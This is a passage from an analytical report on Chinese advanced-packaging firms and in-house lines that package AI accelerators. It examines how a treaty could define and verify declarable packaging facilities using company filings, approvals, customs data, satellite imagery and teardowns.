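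It is also uncertain whether SJ Semiconductor will fill the new lines. 聯合新聞網 reports worries that too much Chinese packaging capacity will open at once around 2028, since a plant takes two to three years to build and demand or technology may have changed by then. SJ Semiconductor replied that it plans capacity from its customers' forecasts and will adjust construction to the market, but it lists unused new capacity among its risks.

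### JCET: a large company with one plant of particular interest

JCET is mainland China's largest packaging firm and the world's third-largest. It held about 12% of the global market and more than 35% of the domestic one in 2025, according to Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion*. JCET (2026) announced in October that its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was RMB 30.95 billion, up 8% from a year earlier.

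Little of that can be attributed to accelerators made in China. JCET has eight production sites across China, South Korea and Singapore, according to its half-year release (長電科技, 2026). Its revenue includes the foreign sites, which a Chinese declaration would presumably leave out. The release doesn't name a controlling shareholder.

JCET Microelectronics (Jiangyin), a subsidiary for high-end packaging, is the most important site. In April 2026, the first-quarter release, 長電科技 (2026), described it as serving chips with high computing power, in stable volume production and adding capacity to meet strong demand. The site was still expanding in October. This is the best evidence that JCET packages accelerators or similar processors in quantity, but it is limited because the release doesn't give the number of units, the type of package or any customer. JCET's XDFOI platform also covers simpler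 packages, which could make up most of the plant's volume.

Sales figures weakly support this. JCET's computing business grew year on year by 14.2% in the first quarter, 40.4% over the first half and 54% over the first nine months. By then it made up 30.9% of revenue, or about RMB 9.6 billion. The Jiangyin plant could explain the very fast growth from the spring onwards, but the computing business also includes memory, interconnect and power components for data centres, and the sites in South Korea and Singapore took on new products for international customers early in the year. The accounts don't separate these sources of growth.

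In June 2026, JCET announced that it would build its own RMB 7.8 billion plant in Lingang. The company said it wanted to expand its high-end capacity faster, according to *China's JCET to build new plant in Shanghai* (Shen, 2026). The first phase, which covers the buildings and buying and installing equipment, should be complete in the second half of 2028. The second phase would add capacity, with its timing depending on demand and on how the first phase goes. In July, JCET set up a wholly owned subsidiary with RMB 4 billion of registered capital to carry out the project.

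Reports disagree about how much JCET has disclosed. Yicai wrote that the company had not given the product mix or planned annual capacity. A month later, *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026), from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, listed lines for dense wiring layers, very fine bumps, large multi-die packages and chiplets (small dies made to be combined in one package), mainly for AI servers and high-end graphics processors. TrendForce didn't say where the list came from. It expected production to begin in the second half of 2028, whereas JCET's timetable commits the company only to having the equipment in place. Customers usually have to qualify a new line before it ships in volume, so meaningful output may not come until 2029.

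JCET's spending continues to rise. In September, it proposed to raise up to RMB 6.5 billion from investors for working capital and five projects, the first of which would expand its packaging platform for high-performance computing, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸三大封測廠獲利都成長 長電科技上半年淨利增79%* (2026). In October, JCET announced that its board had raised the 2026 capital budget from RMB 9.98 billion to 17.31 billion. The company is also preparing pilot lines for glass substrates and for packaging on panels, so not all of the money will go to 2.5D lines.

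### Why "advanced packaging" is too broad to declare

JCET's annual results release, 長電科技 (2026), reports 2025 revenue of RMB 27 billion from "advanced packaging". That is 69% of the company's total revenue of RMB 38.87 billion, and about thirteen times what SJ Semiconductor earned from all multi-die packaging in 2024. But SJ Semiconductor's 85% market share suggests that it dominates accelerator packaging and that JCET has only a small part of it, so JCET's "advanced packaging" revenue is a poor measure of its accelerator work.

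This is because the industry counts many kinds of package as advanced. JCET's technologies range from wafer-level packages and 2.5D and 3D assembly to flip-chip packages and system-in-package modules, which combine several ordinary components. Most of these serve phones, cars, memory products and network equipment. Formal definitions don't narrow the category much. The glossary of SJ Semiconductor's half-year report defines advanced packaging as any method that uses advanced design and integration to rebuild a chip at the package level and effectively raises its functional density. That wording is loose enough to include almost any modern package, or to exclude many of them.

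If a treaty had states declare units of "advanced packaging", accelerators would be too small a share of the total to notice, and a state could hide a large increase in their number without declaring anything false. TrendForce's survey of July 2026 includes an RMB 500 million extension by Mingtai Electronic in Chengdu that should add more than ten billion "advanced packaging" devices a year. It also includes a project by the display maker HKC that would turn out 20 million packaged chips a month for cars and power supplies.

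Measuring in money is no better, because a weak year for phones could offset a large rise in accelerator packaging in the total. SJ Semiconductor's category of multi-die packaging is closer to what an agreement would need, but it still mixes accelerators with phone processors. A workable category would have to describe the product, for instance a package in which a processor die and high-bandwidth memory share an interposer or a bridge. Plants would then report that category separately, even where they don't do so for investors. Their order books should make this easy.

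### Tongfu: high-end work for AMD, little sign of Chinese accelerators

Tongfu Microelectronics describes itself as the second-largest packaging firm in China and the fourth-largest in the world. 每日经济新闻's *通富微电：第三季度净利润同比增199.54%* (2026) reports that its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose 23.7% to RMB 24.89 billion and its net profit rose 256%. That profit, RMB 3.06 billion, is a poor measure of the packaging business. Gains on financial assets contributed nearly RMB 2 billion before tax, according to a broker's note by 仇 (2026), *通富微电(002156)：26Q3扣非利润高增 AI算力驱动先进封装持续成长*. Profit excluding exceptional items rose 77% to RMB 1.38 billion.

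Much of Tongfu's high-end business comes from AMD, the American designer of processors and accelerators. The two companies' joint ventures run plants in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia. *通富微电 2026 年上半年归母净利润 17.17 亿元，同比增长 316.77%* (杨, 2026) reports that both plants had record revenue in the first half of 2026 and that AMD's own data-centre revenue more than doubled. AMD sells server processors as well as accelerators to data centres, so this growth doesn't establish that either plant finishes accelerators. If the Suzhou plant did, a Chinese declaration would include units that belong to an American company and may leave the country as soon as they pass their tests. Those units would count as production but not as part of China's stock.

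The evidence that Tongfu also does 2.5D work for Chinese designers consists mostly of claims about its technology. The company says its multi-layer stacking is industry-leading, and it has a platform called VISIONS for combining several dies. 仇 expects demand from Chinese accelerator designers to help the company.

The opposing evidence is more specific. The same note, dated December 2026, describes 2.5D and 3D packaging as research Tongfu is still advancing. SJ Semiconductor's listing announcement includes Tongfu among firms still establishing themselves in multi-die packaging. In January 2026, Tongfu announced that it would raise RMB 4.4 billion by selling new shares to selected investors. The money was for four projects that mainly extend its existing processes, according to TrendForce's *China's OSATs Step Up* (2026). The projects cover memory, cars, wafer-level packaging, and computing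 and communications, and each may take three years to build.

Tongfu probably wasn't packaging Chinese accelerators on interposers in large numbers in 2026, but that isn't settled. The company spent RMB 7.77 billion on plant and other long-term assets in the first nine months of the year, 75% more than in the same period of 2025, and its construction in progress nearly doubled to RMB 6.17 billion. This is far more than the share sale would pay for. 仇 links the increase to high-end lines but doesn't say how many of them will do 2.5D work. Tongfu also already packages AMD's large processors, so it has many of the necessary skills.

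### Huatian, Forehope and the newcomers

Huatian Technology belongs on a list of possible producers more for its size than for any known work on accelerators. Its main project in mid-2026 was an RMB 3 billion expansion in Nanjing for memory packaging, including the controller chips in solid-state drives. Data centres use these components, but an accelerator count would not include them.

Forehope Electronic has a more relevant plan, announced in June 2026, for an RMB 10.3 billion base in Yuyao, near Ningbo. It will include a 2.5D line alongside lines for bumping, flip-chip packages and wire-bonded packages. The intended products are AI processors for devices outside data centres, control chips for cars and high-end analogue chips. Construction is to take eight years, and the announcement doesn't give the 2.5D line's opening date or size. Negotiators would have to decide whether a chip for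 a car or a camera counts as an AI chip before they could decide whether the line belongs in a declaration. Forehope is also planning an RMB 2.1 billion plant in Malaysia for system-in-package products.

Union Semiconductor (Hefei) is less often mentioned but may turn out to matter more. In July 2026, one of its subsidiaries launched a project of at least RMB 7.5 billion in Shanghai's Jiading district, targeting AI servers and high-performance computing. The project's three core technologies are very fine bonding, dense wiring and large-area integration of different dies, which together come close to 2.5D packaging. It is unknown whether the project will reach volume production.

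TrendForce counted nearly ten advanced packaging projects announced between May and July, worth almost RMB 40 billion, and called its statistics incomplete. The survey seems to omit SJ Semiconductor, the largest known merchant producer of 2.5D packages. SJ began two plants in the same months at a cost of nearly RMB 20 billion, but the eight projects TrendForce describes already make up about RMB 36 billion of its total, and the remainder is too small to include SJ's plants. A verifier who drew up the initial list of plants from such surveys would need to check it against company filings.

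### The merchant firms compared

The table shows the position in late 2026. "Not established" means that the filings, releases and reports discussed above don't settle the point, not that the value is zero.

| Firm | Controlling shareholder | Latest revenue (RMB) | 2.5D work | Accelerator customers | 2.5D capacity now | Announced expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SJ Semiconductor | None | 3.41 billion, January to June 2026 | Large-scale production on silicon interposers | Filings give no names; press reports name Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon | Not established | 16,000 wafers a month of multi-die packaging and 4,000 of 3D stacking; two more plants for about 19.8 billion, capacity not established |
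| JCET | Not established | 30.95 billion, January to September 2026 | Claims volume production on a platform that includes 2.5D; the 2.5D share is not established | Not established | Not established | Shanghai plant for 7.8 billion, first phase due in the second half of 2028, capacity not established |
| Tongfu | Not established | 24.89 billion, January to September 2026 | In development; volume production not established | AMD is a major customer, but accelerator work is not established | Not established | Four projects linked to a 4.4 billion share sale; 2.5D share not established |
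| Huatian | Not established | Not established | Still building its position, according to a rival | Not established | Not established | 3 billion in Nanjing, for memory packaging |
| Forehope | Not established | Not established | One line planned | Not established | Not established | 10.3 billion over eight years; size of the 2.5D line not established |

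## In-house packaging lines at chip designers, foundries and memory makers

In-house packaging lines are much harder to document than those of merchant firms. Press reports link Huawei to a group of new chip plants around Shenzhen, but they describe wafer fabs and an equipment maker. They don't establish that an in-house 2.5D line exists, and they give no capacity figure for one. The closest documented case is SJ Semiconductor, an independent company that earns about three quarters of its revenue from one customer. A declaration rule would have to cover both in-house lines and independent companies that rely on one customer, so it can't depend on who owns a plant or whether the plant sells its services.

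### Huawei and the plants linked to it

The claim that Huawei makes its own chips goes back to a Financial Times report from spring 2025. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025), the newspaper found that Huawei was building a line in Shenzhen for phone processors and Ascend chips, its first attempt to produce high-end chips itself. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* describes satellite images of three new plants at Guanlan, in Shenzhen, where construction began in 2022. The Financial Times attributed the two plants other than Huawei's to SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking equipment, and SwaySure, which makes DRAM, the ordinary memory used to build HBM.

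The operator of the supposed Huawei plant is in dispute. Unnamed sources told DIGITIMES that it probably belongs to SWX, which appears to be another name for SwaySure. A satellite analysis by The Elec, a South Korean trade publication, also attributes three fabs to SWX. If SWX does run the plant, it may make memory instead of Ascend processors. The satellite images show large buildings, but not which chips are made inside or whether any hall contains bonding machines.

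DIGITIMES also counts nine fabs at three other companies linked to Huawei, with five at SiEn and two each at PXW and PST. Eight of them process 12-inch wafers, the size that 2.5D lines use, but most modern fabs use that size, so this is weak evidence that they do packaging.

None of this rules out a Huawei packaging line. A 7 nm fab produces processor wafers, but someone still has to bump them, bond the dies to memory and mount the modules. SJ Semiconductor could do all of that work, or Huawei could do part of it at one of these sites.

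### SMIC and the memory makers

The foundry SMIC owned most of SJ Semiconductor, a packaging business, until 2021. It is unclear whether SMIC has since built a 2.5D line of its own. It would have some advantages if it tried, since making interposers is similar to ordinary foundry work and TSMC has shown that a foundry can also run a packaging business.

A memory maker needs something close to a packaging line to produce HBM. Liao's *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* lists through-silicon vias, electroplating, thinning, temporary bonding and testing among the difficult steps in HBM, and most of these also occur on a 2.5D line. But a stacking line produces memory stacks, so a declaration would have to record it as a source of components. Otherwise the same accelerator could be counted twice, once for its memory and once as a finished unit.

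Liao writes that the growth of CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker, raises the question of whether it will build HBM capability, but gives no site or capacity for a stacking line. In September 2025, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu announced that new Ascend chips would use HBM designed by Huawei, according to Capital Brief, but the company did not say who would fabricate the chips. Xu's announcement is the only company statement in the table below, and everything else there comes from press reports or analysts.

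| Company | Site | Reported function | Stage | Basis of the claim | In-house 2.5D line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (operator disputed) | Guanlan, Shenzhen | 7 nm processors for phones and Ascend | Under construction in spring 2025 | Financial Times, via TrendForce and heise online | Not established |
| SwaySure | Guanlan, Shenzhen | DRAM | One plant operating, or three | Financial Times; The Elec, via DIGITIMES | Not established |
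| PXW and PST | Shenzhen area | Contract chipmaking; phone chips at PST | Planned according to heise online, operating according to DIGITIMES | Press reports | Not established |
| Huawei's HBM | Not established | Memory for new Ascend chips | Announced in September 2025 for chips due from 2026 | Huawei, via Capital Brief | Manufacturer not established |
| CXMT | Not established | DRAM, possibly HBM later | HBM stage not established | Liao | Not established |
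| SMIC | Not established | Foundry | Sold its packaging affiliate in 2021 | Prospectus digest by 陈 and 李 | Not established |

Estimates of China's packaging capacity should list these companies' capacity as unknown rather than zero. An estimate that counts only merchant firms is a minimum.

### Why a company would package its own accelerators

Chinese accelerator designers have few packaging suppliers. SJ Semiconductor earned about 85% of mainland 2.5D packaging revenue in 2024, and it has been on the US Entity List since 2020. A designer that depends on it risks the plant running short of tools or giving capacity to a competitor. An in-house line would remove only the second risk, because it would need the same restricted tools. It would also need the same scarce HBM.

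A customer large enough to fill a packaging line might also reasonably prefer to package in-house and keep the supplier's margin. According to 陈 and 李, 2.5D packaging and the associated testing now contribute almost as much value to a mainstream AI chip as fabricating the advanced wafer. SJ Semiconductor's gross margin rose from 6.85% in 2022 to 31.64% in the first half of 2025.

An outside packaging firm also learns the size of each die, the number of memory stacks and the monthly volume of a customer's product, often before the product is announced. Huawei has reason to care about this, since it published a schedule for its Ascend chips but did not name their manufacturer.

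The technical case for in-house packaging is about yield. 陈 and 李 note that probing results help the foundry and the bumping line correct their processes. When separate companies run these steps, each has an incentive to blame the other for a failed package and may hold back the data that would settle it. A single company can trace the failure through its own records. ijiwei's *Huawei explores IC product breakthroughs through advanced packaging and optimizing system architecture* adds another motive for Huawei, which would gain proprietary knowledge and trained staff from packaging and could later use them in chip manufacturing.

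HBM makes this coordination harder. The package determines how the processor and memory exchange data, draw power and shed heat, so a change to either can force a change on the packaging line. Huawei now designs both and has promised a new release every year. Its engineers would have to agree on each change with an outside plant on that schedule, unless Huawei had its own packaging line.

The main argument against Huawei packaging chips in-house is the time needed to build a line. SJ Semiconductor launched its multi-die packaging brand in 2019 and, according to 陈 and 李, was still building the platform and validating early products in 2022. It already had years of experience with bumping by then. A designer starting from nothing would probably need at least as long, unless it hired an experienced team or took over an existing line. Huawei also has less to gain from its own line if, as the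 press reports, SJ Semiconductor already does most of its work for Huawei.

### What disappears from public view

Most of what outsiders know about SJ Semiconductor is public because the company decided to sell shares. The digest by 陈 and 李 covers the revenue and margin of each business, the types of machine it bought each year, project budgets and the wafer capacity it plans to add. The company has had to report regularly since the listing, and its half-year report for 2026 is 179 pages long.

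An in-house packaging line may produce none of this information. It doesn't bill customers, so its work appears only as a cost within a larger company. Huawei isn't publicly listed and has no prospectus. A listed foundry publishes accounts, but it can sell a packaged chip at a single price without reporting packaging as a separate segment.

An in-house line may also be hard to identify from its site. A new merchant plant usually has its own land, a groundbreaking ceremony and an announced investment, while an in-house line can occupy part of a fab that already has clean rooms, chemical supply and heavy power use. The line uses many of the same tools as the fab, so even a leaked purchase list might not show whether an etching machine was for transistors or interposers.

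Some traces would remain in suppliers' disclosures and in the chips themselves. Suppliers may disclose sales when they list on a stock exchange. MaxOne, which makes the needle cards used to probe wafers, has prepared a prospectus for a Shanghai listing, according to Kharon. Analysts can also buy a chip and take it apart. TechInsights' *Kunpeng 920 Huawei SROCV120 And ROCV135CS Advanced Packaging Quick Look Analysis* compares two versions of a Huawei server processor that contain the same dies but were packaged in different countries with different technologies. A teardown can therefore show that a second packaging source exists, but a few purchased chips can't show how many each source packaged. Because the same dies can be packaged in different places, an accelerator's design alone doesn't identify the plant that packaged it.

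### SJ Semiconductor: a merchant plant with one main customer

SJ Semiconductor's (盛合晶微) dependence on its largest customer grew quickly. The percentages below come from the company's listing announcement, and the amounts are those percentages multiplied by total revenue.

| Period | Largest customer's share | Top five customers' share | Revenue from the largest (RMB) | Revenue from all others (RMB) |
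|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40.56% | 72.83% | 0.66 billion | 0.97 billion |
| 2023 | 68.91% | 87.97% | 2.09 billion | 0.94 billion |
| 2024 | 73.45% | 89.48% | 3.46 billion | 1.25 billion |
| First half of 2025 | 74.40% | 90.87% | 2.36 billion | 0.81 billion |

If the largest customer was the same company from 2022 to 2024, it accounted for about 91% of SJ Semiconductor's revenue growth over that period, and sales to all other customers rose by less than RMB 300 million.

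In the prospectus's warning about customer concentration, as repeated in the announcement, this buyer is identified only as "第一大客户" (the largest customer). The name Huawei still rests on press reports, including one from 聯合新聞網 and Wang's *SJ Semiconductor advances 3D packaging as key Huawei partner*. Huawei is a likely candidate because few Chinese chip designers could place orders worth RMB 3.46 billion in a year, but a verifier should treat the name as unconfirmed until it sees the contracts.

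SJ Semiconductor's plant already works like an in-house line in some respects. The company told investors that it processes chips to customers' specifications and produces only to order, and it has long-term framework agreements with some of its main customers. A large buyer could therefore influence what the plant builds and when, without owning any of it.

But no customer controls SJ Semiconductor, and competing designers reportedly use it too. One of them, Hygon, was a strategic investor in the April 2026 share sale, as was an affiliate of MetaX, another accelerator designer. The strategic investors, who also included the foundry Hua Hong and SJ Semiconductor's own employees, received about 3.7% of the company in total. The stakes are too small to give any designer control, but they suggest that several want reliable access to its packaging capacity.

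SJ Semiconductor as a whole is a merchant firm, but one of its lines could still be in-house in practice. Wang reports that the company has completed a third production facility in Jiangyin, called J2C. If one customer reserved a whole building there, it would function much like a line the customer owned. Nothing published establishes that such an arrangement exists. But a rule that treated merchant and in-house lines differently would give companies a reason to create one, or to describe an existing one in whichever way required less disclosure.

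### Defining a declarable facility

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves the definition of a production facility to an annex. None of the obvious definitions fits in-house lines well.

Ownership is a poor test because Huawei's links to its suppliers vary so much. TrendForce reports that Huawei holds 4% of Vertilite, which makes optical chips, and describes SiCarrier only as "reportedly linked" to Huawei. A Huawei investment arm bought a stake in MaxOne in 2021, and a senior Huawei employee joined MaxOne's board a year later. A rule covering only majority-owned plants would miss this kind of influence, but lowering the threshold to 4% would bring in companies that have nothing to do with packaging.

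A definition based on selling packaging services would exclude every in-house line. One based on a site's main purpose would be almost as inadequate, because the state could truthfully list a complex as a wafer fab and omit the packaging hall inside it. Listing every plant with suitable tools would include these lines, but also much of the ordinary chip industry.

The best definition of a declarable facility is probably based on what happens on the line. It could, for example, cover any line, regardless of location or owner, that joins a processor die and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package or has the equipment installed to do so. Installed equipment matters because an idle line still has capacity. This definition would cover SJ Semiconductor's relevant lines and any at Huawei or SMIC, but not lines that package only phone chips. Plants that supply interposers or HBM stacks, or that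 mount and test the modules, would need separate entries so that inspectors could match each plant's shipments with the next plant's receipts.

Each entry should describe a single line, not a company or a site. It should name the owner, the operator and the designer of the chips, because at a place like Guanlan these could be three different companies. It must also show which clean rooms and tools the line shares with a fab. Governments will dislike this requirement, since inspectors checking a packaging hall might need to see equipment used for advanced wafers.

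The agreement also needs a rule for pilot lines. Huawei has ten research sites run through eight affiliates, according to DIGITIMES, and a definition limited to factories would exempt any packaging done there. Some exemption for research is reasonable, but it should be a single allowance for the whole country rather than one for each line. If the agreement ignored any line making fewer than 500 accelerators a month, ten such lines could together make nearly 60,000 a year without a declaration, enough to fill more than three of Huawei's planned SuperPods, which link up to 15,488 accelerators each. The drawback of a national allowance is that the state would have to report its small lines as well.

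## What outsiders can see of Chinese packaging capacity

Public sources usually show where China's listed packaging firms have their plants, who owns them and how much the firms invest. They are much less informative about how many 2.5D wafers a plant could process, and less still about how many it did process. For in-house lines, even the location is often uncertain. An outsider comparing a Chinese declaration with public sources would notice if it omitted an SJ Semiconductor plant, but probably not if it listed the plant at half its true capacity.

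### Stock-exchange filings

A company discloses the most when it first sells shares. In March 2026, SJ Semiconductor announced that its full prospectus and annexes were on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (盛合晶微, 2026). The digest by 陈 and 李 includes tables of the main types of machine the company bought each year from 2022 to mid-2025, cost estimates for both expansion projects and accounts for the main subsidiaries. The machine tables are especially useful because a plant that buys many plating tools and few bonders is probably expanding its bumping rather than its 2.5D assembly.

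After the listing, investors get regular accounts but less information about the machinery. Chinese listed companies publish results every quarter, so revenue figures are seldom more than a few months old. Other details can be much older. The latest customer shares in 盛合晶微's April 2026 listing announcement, for example, covered the six months to June 2025.

Headcount is a cruder indicator. SJ Semiconductor had 875 research staff in June 2026, or 13.03% of its workforce, which implies about 6,700 employees. A jump in total headcount would suggest that the company was opening new lines, but not which kind.

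One weakness of capacity targets in filings is that their units can be unclear. 陈 and 李 report that SJ Semiconductor plans to add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-die packaging, but not whether these are interposer wafers or the reassembled wafers used for phone packages. Another weakness is that companies benefit from announcing capacity long before they have it. JCET's shares rose by the daily limit to a record close after it announced its Shanghai plant, Yicai reported, although the first phase isn't due until the second half of 2028.

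### What issuers may withhold

Chinese securities rules let companies leave out state secrets and, under certain conditions, commercial secrets. Customers' names and process details that competitors could copy are obvious candidates. The stock exchange can challenge these omissions, and its questions and the company's answers are often public.

One such inquiry involved Jilin Sino-Microelectronics, a chipmaker with no known 2.5D business. The company had declined to name the main recipients of its payments for equipment and other long-term assets, citing commercial secrecy. It spent RMB 3.48 billion in cash on such assets between 2019 and 2023, according to the auditor's reply to the stock exchange, 众华会计师事务所's *对《关于吉林华微电子股份有限公司2023年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函》中相关问题的专项说明* (2024). In the 2023 audit, the auditor questioned whether RMB 1.48 billion of payments had commercial substance. In May 2024, the stock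 exchange asked for the recipients' names, founding dates, registered capital and any ties to the company.

The case shows a risk in estimating capacity from capital spending. A company may book money as construction in progress without having bought a machine with it, and a secrecy claim can keep outsiders from finding out for years. Nothing suggests that SJ Semiconductor's spending has this problem.

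It is unclear whether SJ Semiconductor claimed an exemption. Its listing announcement gives the largest customer's share of sales but not its name. However, the announcement refers investors to the prospectus for anything it doesn't cover, so the omission is weak evidence of an exemption. If the prospectus uses a consistent code such as "Customer A", outsiders could still tell whether the same buyer ranked first every year.

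These exemptions protect companies from competitors and foreign governments that read public filings. A confidential declaration to an international inspectorate would reduce the worry about competitors, but the Chinese government would still have to lift state secrecy for its own declaration.

### Construction and environmental approvals

A new chip plant in China needs an environmental assessment before construction, and local authorities normally publish at least part of it. For an electronics plant, the assessment usually describes the planned products, annual design output, main machines, chemicals and waste. Unlisted companies need this approval too, so the assessment could be the best public source on their production lines.

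An assessment may appear a year or more before production begins. This gives early warning, but the company may later build only the first phase or buy different machines than the assessment describes. The public version can also leave out commercial and state secrets. If a designer or foundry put a packaging hall inside an existing fab, the only trace might be an amendment to the fab's approval.

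The right document can be hard to find because the applicant is often a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. SJ Semiconductor's Shanghai plant belongs to 东盛合芯, and TrendForce identifies Shanghai Zhenglong Xinchuang Microelectronics as the company behind Union Semiconductor's project. A search for either parent company could miss its plant. If the parent is listed, its periodic reports name its subsidiaries. For private companies, which publish no such list, China's company registry may show some of the links.

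Provincial lists of major investments are easier to find but less informative. SJ Semiconductor's multi-die project was on Jiangsu's list in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so adding up the annual lists would count it three times. A search limited to new land purchases would have missed both projects in the prospectus, because they involve new buildings on the company's existing site.

### Equipment makers' sales and customs data

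Packaging plants buy machines before they start production, so equipment sales can be an early sign of new capacity. Some of the sellers are listed companies, and their regulators ask useful questions. In June 2026, the Chinese equipment maker Hwatsing was seeking up to RMB 4 billion from investors, partly for a manufacturing base in Shanghai. The Shanghai exchange asked how far Hwatsing's thinning machines had progressed, how much revenue they had earned and how much capacity the company would add for each product (立信会计师事务所, *关于华海清科股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票申请文件的审核问询函的回复*, 2026).

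A rise in sales of thinning machines could reflect more 2.5D packaging, since every silicon interposer has to be ground down, but it could also reflect more production of HBM or phones. 陈 and 李 describe very thin chips as a fast-growing market that SJ Semiconductor serves through its wafer-level packaging business. An outsider who learned that ten thinning machines had gone to Jiangyin would therefore still not know whether any were used for accelerators. Sales figures can also lag deliveries by months, because equipment makers tend to record a sale only when the customer accepts the machine.

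Customs data is more timely, with new figures every month, but its categories are broad, so a bonder for large interposers may share a code with machines that assemble ordinary chips. Breaking imports down by province is of limited help because SJ Semiconductor, JCET's high-end plant, Tongfu's joint venture with AMD and Huatian's memory project are all in Jiangsu.

Import data will probably also become less informative over time. SJ Semiconductor says it is moving towards local suppliers, and its research programme covers locally made equipment and materials. If Chinese machines replace foreign ones, imports could fall while capacity rises. An analyst who followed only customs figures might then wrongly conclude that export controls had stopped the expansion.

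### Satellite images

Commercial satellites can photograph a building site within days, and their archives make it possible to date the work. For a chip or packaging plant, an analyst would look at several features:

- The size of the roof gives the ground area of the building, and shadows give its height. Together they limit the floor space, and so the number of machines that could fit.
- Clean rooms need large amounts of filtered air, so a wide building with few windows and heavy ventilation equipment probably contains one.
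- A separate utility building, cooling towers, gas tanks and water treatment suggest the scale of production the owner has planned for.
- The substation limits the power supply, though owners often install more than they need at first.
- Heat or vapour from the cooling equipment can suggest that the plant is running. It is much weaker evidence of how many wafers pass through.

None of these features distinguishes accelerator packaging from phone-chip packaging. Both need clean rooms, plating baths, lithography, pure water and steady power, and the machines that set a 2.5D line apart are indoors. SJ Semiconductor's new plant in Jiangyin will serve all three of its businesses. If the company gave multi-die work a quarter of the floor instead of half, the pictures would look the same, but the plant's capacity for accelerators would be about half as large.

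In one published case, images of a disputed plant at Guanlan in Shenzhen show the building but not whether it belongs to Huawei or to a memory maker, so outsiders can't tell from them what it makes. More images of the roof would be unlikely to settle the question.

Images would be more useful once a state had declared the coordinates and outline of each packaging building. Other governments could then watch, without entering the site, for extensions, new power lines or an undeclared building next door, and a change would give them a specific reason to ask for access. The images would not show a conversion inside an existing building.

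### Teardowns of finished accelerators

A laboratory that opens an accelerator can measure its dies, count the memory stacks and determine whether the interposer is silicon, organic or a bridge type. Markings may show the HBM maker and the date of packaging. For the process and product fields of a declaration, this physical evidence is better than anything in a filing. But the laboratory needs a chip to examine, and accelerators that go straight into a Chinese company's own data centres may not reach a foreign laboratory for a long time.

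Each new accelerator model needs its own teardown. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a strategy in which Huawei compensates for its less advanced manufacturing process with smaller dies and advanced packaging. If Huawei did this, the number of dies per accelerator could rise from one generation to the next, and an estimate based on the old design would be wrong.

Serial numbers might also give a rough idea of how many units a maker has produced, which a teardown normally can't. During the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks. If a maker numbers its units consecutively from 1, and an analyst has a random sample of *k* units whose highest number is *m*, a good estimate of the total is *m*(1 + 1/*k*) − 1. For a sample of five accelerators whose highest number is 60,000, the estimate is about 72,000.

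A manufacturer could easily defeat the method by scrambling its serial numbers or starting each batch at a different point. The sample is also unlikely to be random, since a laboratory may buy all its chips from one dealer who received a single shipment. The method is still worth trying for past production, because companies numbered those chips before any agreement gave them a reason to interfere.

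### Analysts' estimates

Published figures on Chinese packaging capacity are less comparable than they look. The table includes the main figures discussed so far and a global forecast from DIGITIMES that analysts could use as a starting point. DIGITIMES uses "CoWoS-like" to mean packaging similar to TSMC's CoWoS from other suppliers.

| Published | Source | Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
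| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 1.313 million wafers, 28% of them CoWoS-like | World capacity during 2026 | Forecast |
| November 2025 | 陈 and 李 | 16,000 wafers a month of multi-die packaging and 4,000 of 3D stacking | SJ Semiconductor's planned additions | Company prospectus |
| November 2025 | 陈 and 李 | 85% | SJ Semiconductor's share of mainland 2.5D revenue in 2024 | Consultancy in the prospectus |
| January 2026 | TrendForce | RMB 4.4 billion | Tongfu's planned share sale | Company announcement |
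| July 2026 | TrendForce | Almost RMB 40 billion | Nearly ten advanced packaging projects | Collected announcements |

None of these five figures is an estimate of China's current 2.5D capacity, and they can't be combined to make one. They refer to different years and places, and three aren't in wafers. Some of the units are also hard to interpret. For example, TrendForce gives the planned output of HKC's plant in "12-inch-equivalent packaged chips", which mixes a measure of wafers with a count of chips.

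Reports that give the same number may also share a single source, in which case their agreement doesn't corroborate it. TrendForce's figure for Tongfu came from the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei, which was reporting the company's own announcement.

The DIGITIMES forecast allows a rough ceiling for SJ Semiconductor. It put TSMC's capacity at 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up 26% in a year, which implies an average of about 79,000 a month during the year. That is 72% of the world total. The other 28%, the CoWoS-like share, comes to about 31,000 wafers a month, or 368,000 in the year. SJ Semiconductor would have to share that with Amkor and every other supplier outside TSMC.

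If SJ Semiconductor's planned capacity of 16,000 wafers a month were all used for 2.5D packages throughout 2026, it would make up just over half of the CoWoS-like total that DIGITIMES forecast outside TSMC. That seems high for one company, given Amkor's expansion and the Taiwanese suppliers. Either much of the project wasn't yet producing 2.5D packages, or the forecast was too low.

There is some reason to doubt the forecast. DIGITIMES thought a shortage of this type of packaging was relatively unlikely in 2026, partly because US restrictions would sharply reduce accelerator exports to China. But by late 2026, demand exceeded capacity, and suppliers may have responded by building more than DIGITIMES expected. The forecast may also omit in-house lines, in which case China's total capacity could be higher even if the figure for merchant firms is correct.

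An analyst could instead try to estimate SJ Semiconductor's capacity from its accounts, for example from its capital spending. The company paid RMB 12.3 billion for plant, equipment and other long-term assets between 2022 and mid-2025. If capacity had cost the same as in its planned multi-die project, that would have paid for capacity of about 23,000 wafers a month. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the money went to wafer-level packaging, separate bumping work and machines that had not yet arrived.

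The other method estimates throughput by dividing revenue by the price per wafer. SJ Semiconductor earned RMB 1.83 billion from multi-die packaging in the first half of 2026, or about RMB 305 million a month. Its price per wafer isn't public, so the prices used here are hypothetical. At RMB 30,000 a wafer, the company would have processed about 10,000 wafers a month, and at RMB 60,000 about 5,000. Both estimates include the stacked packages it makes for phones and watches.

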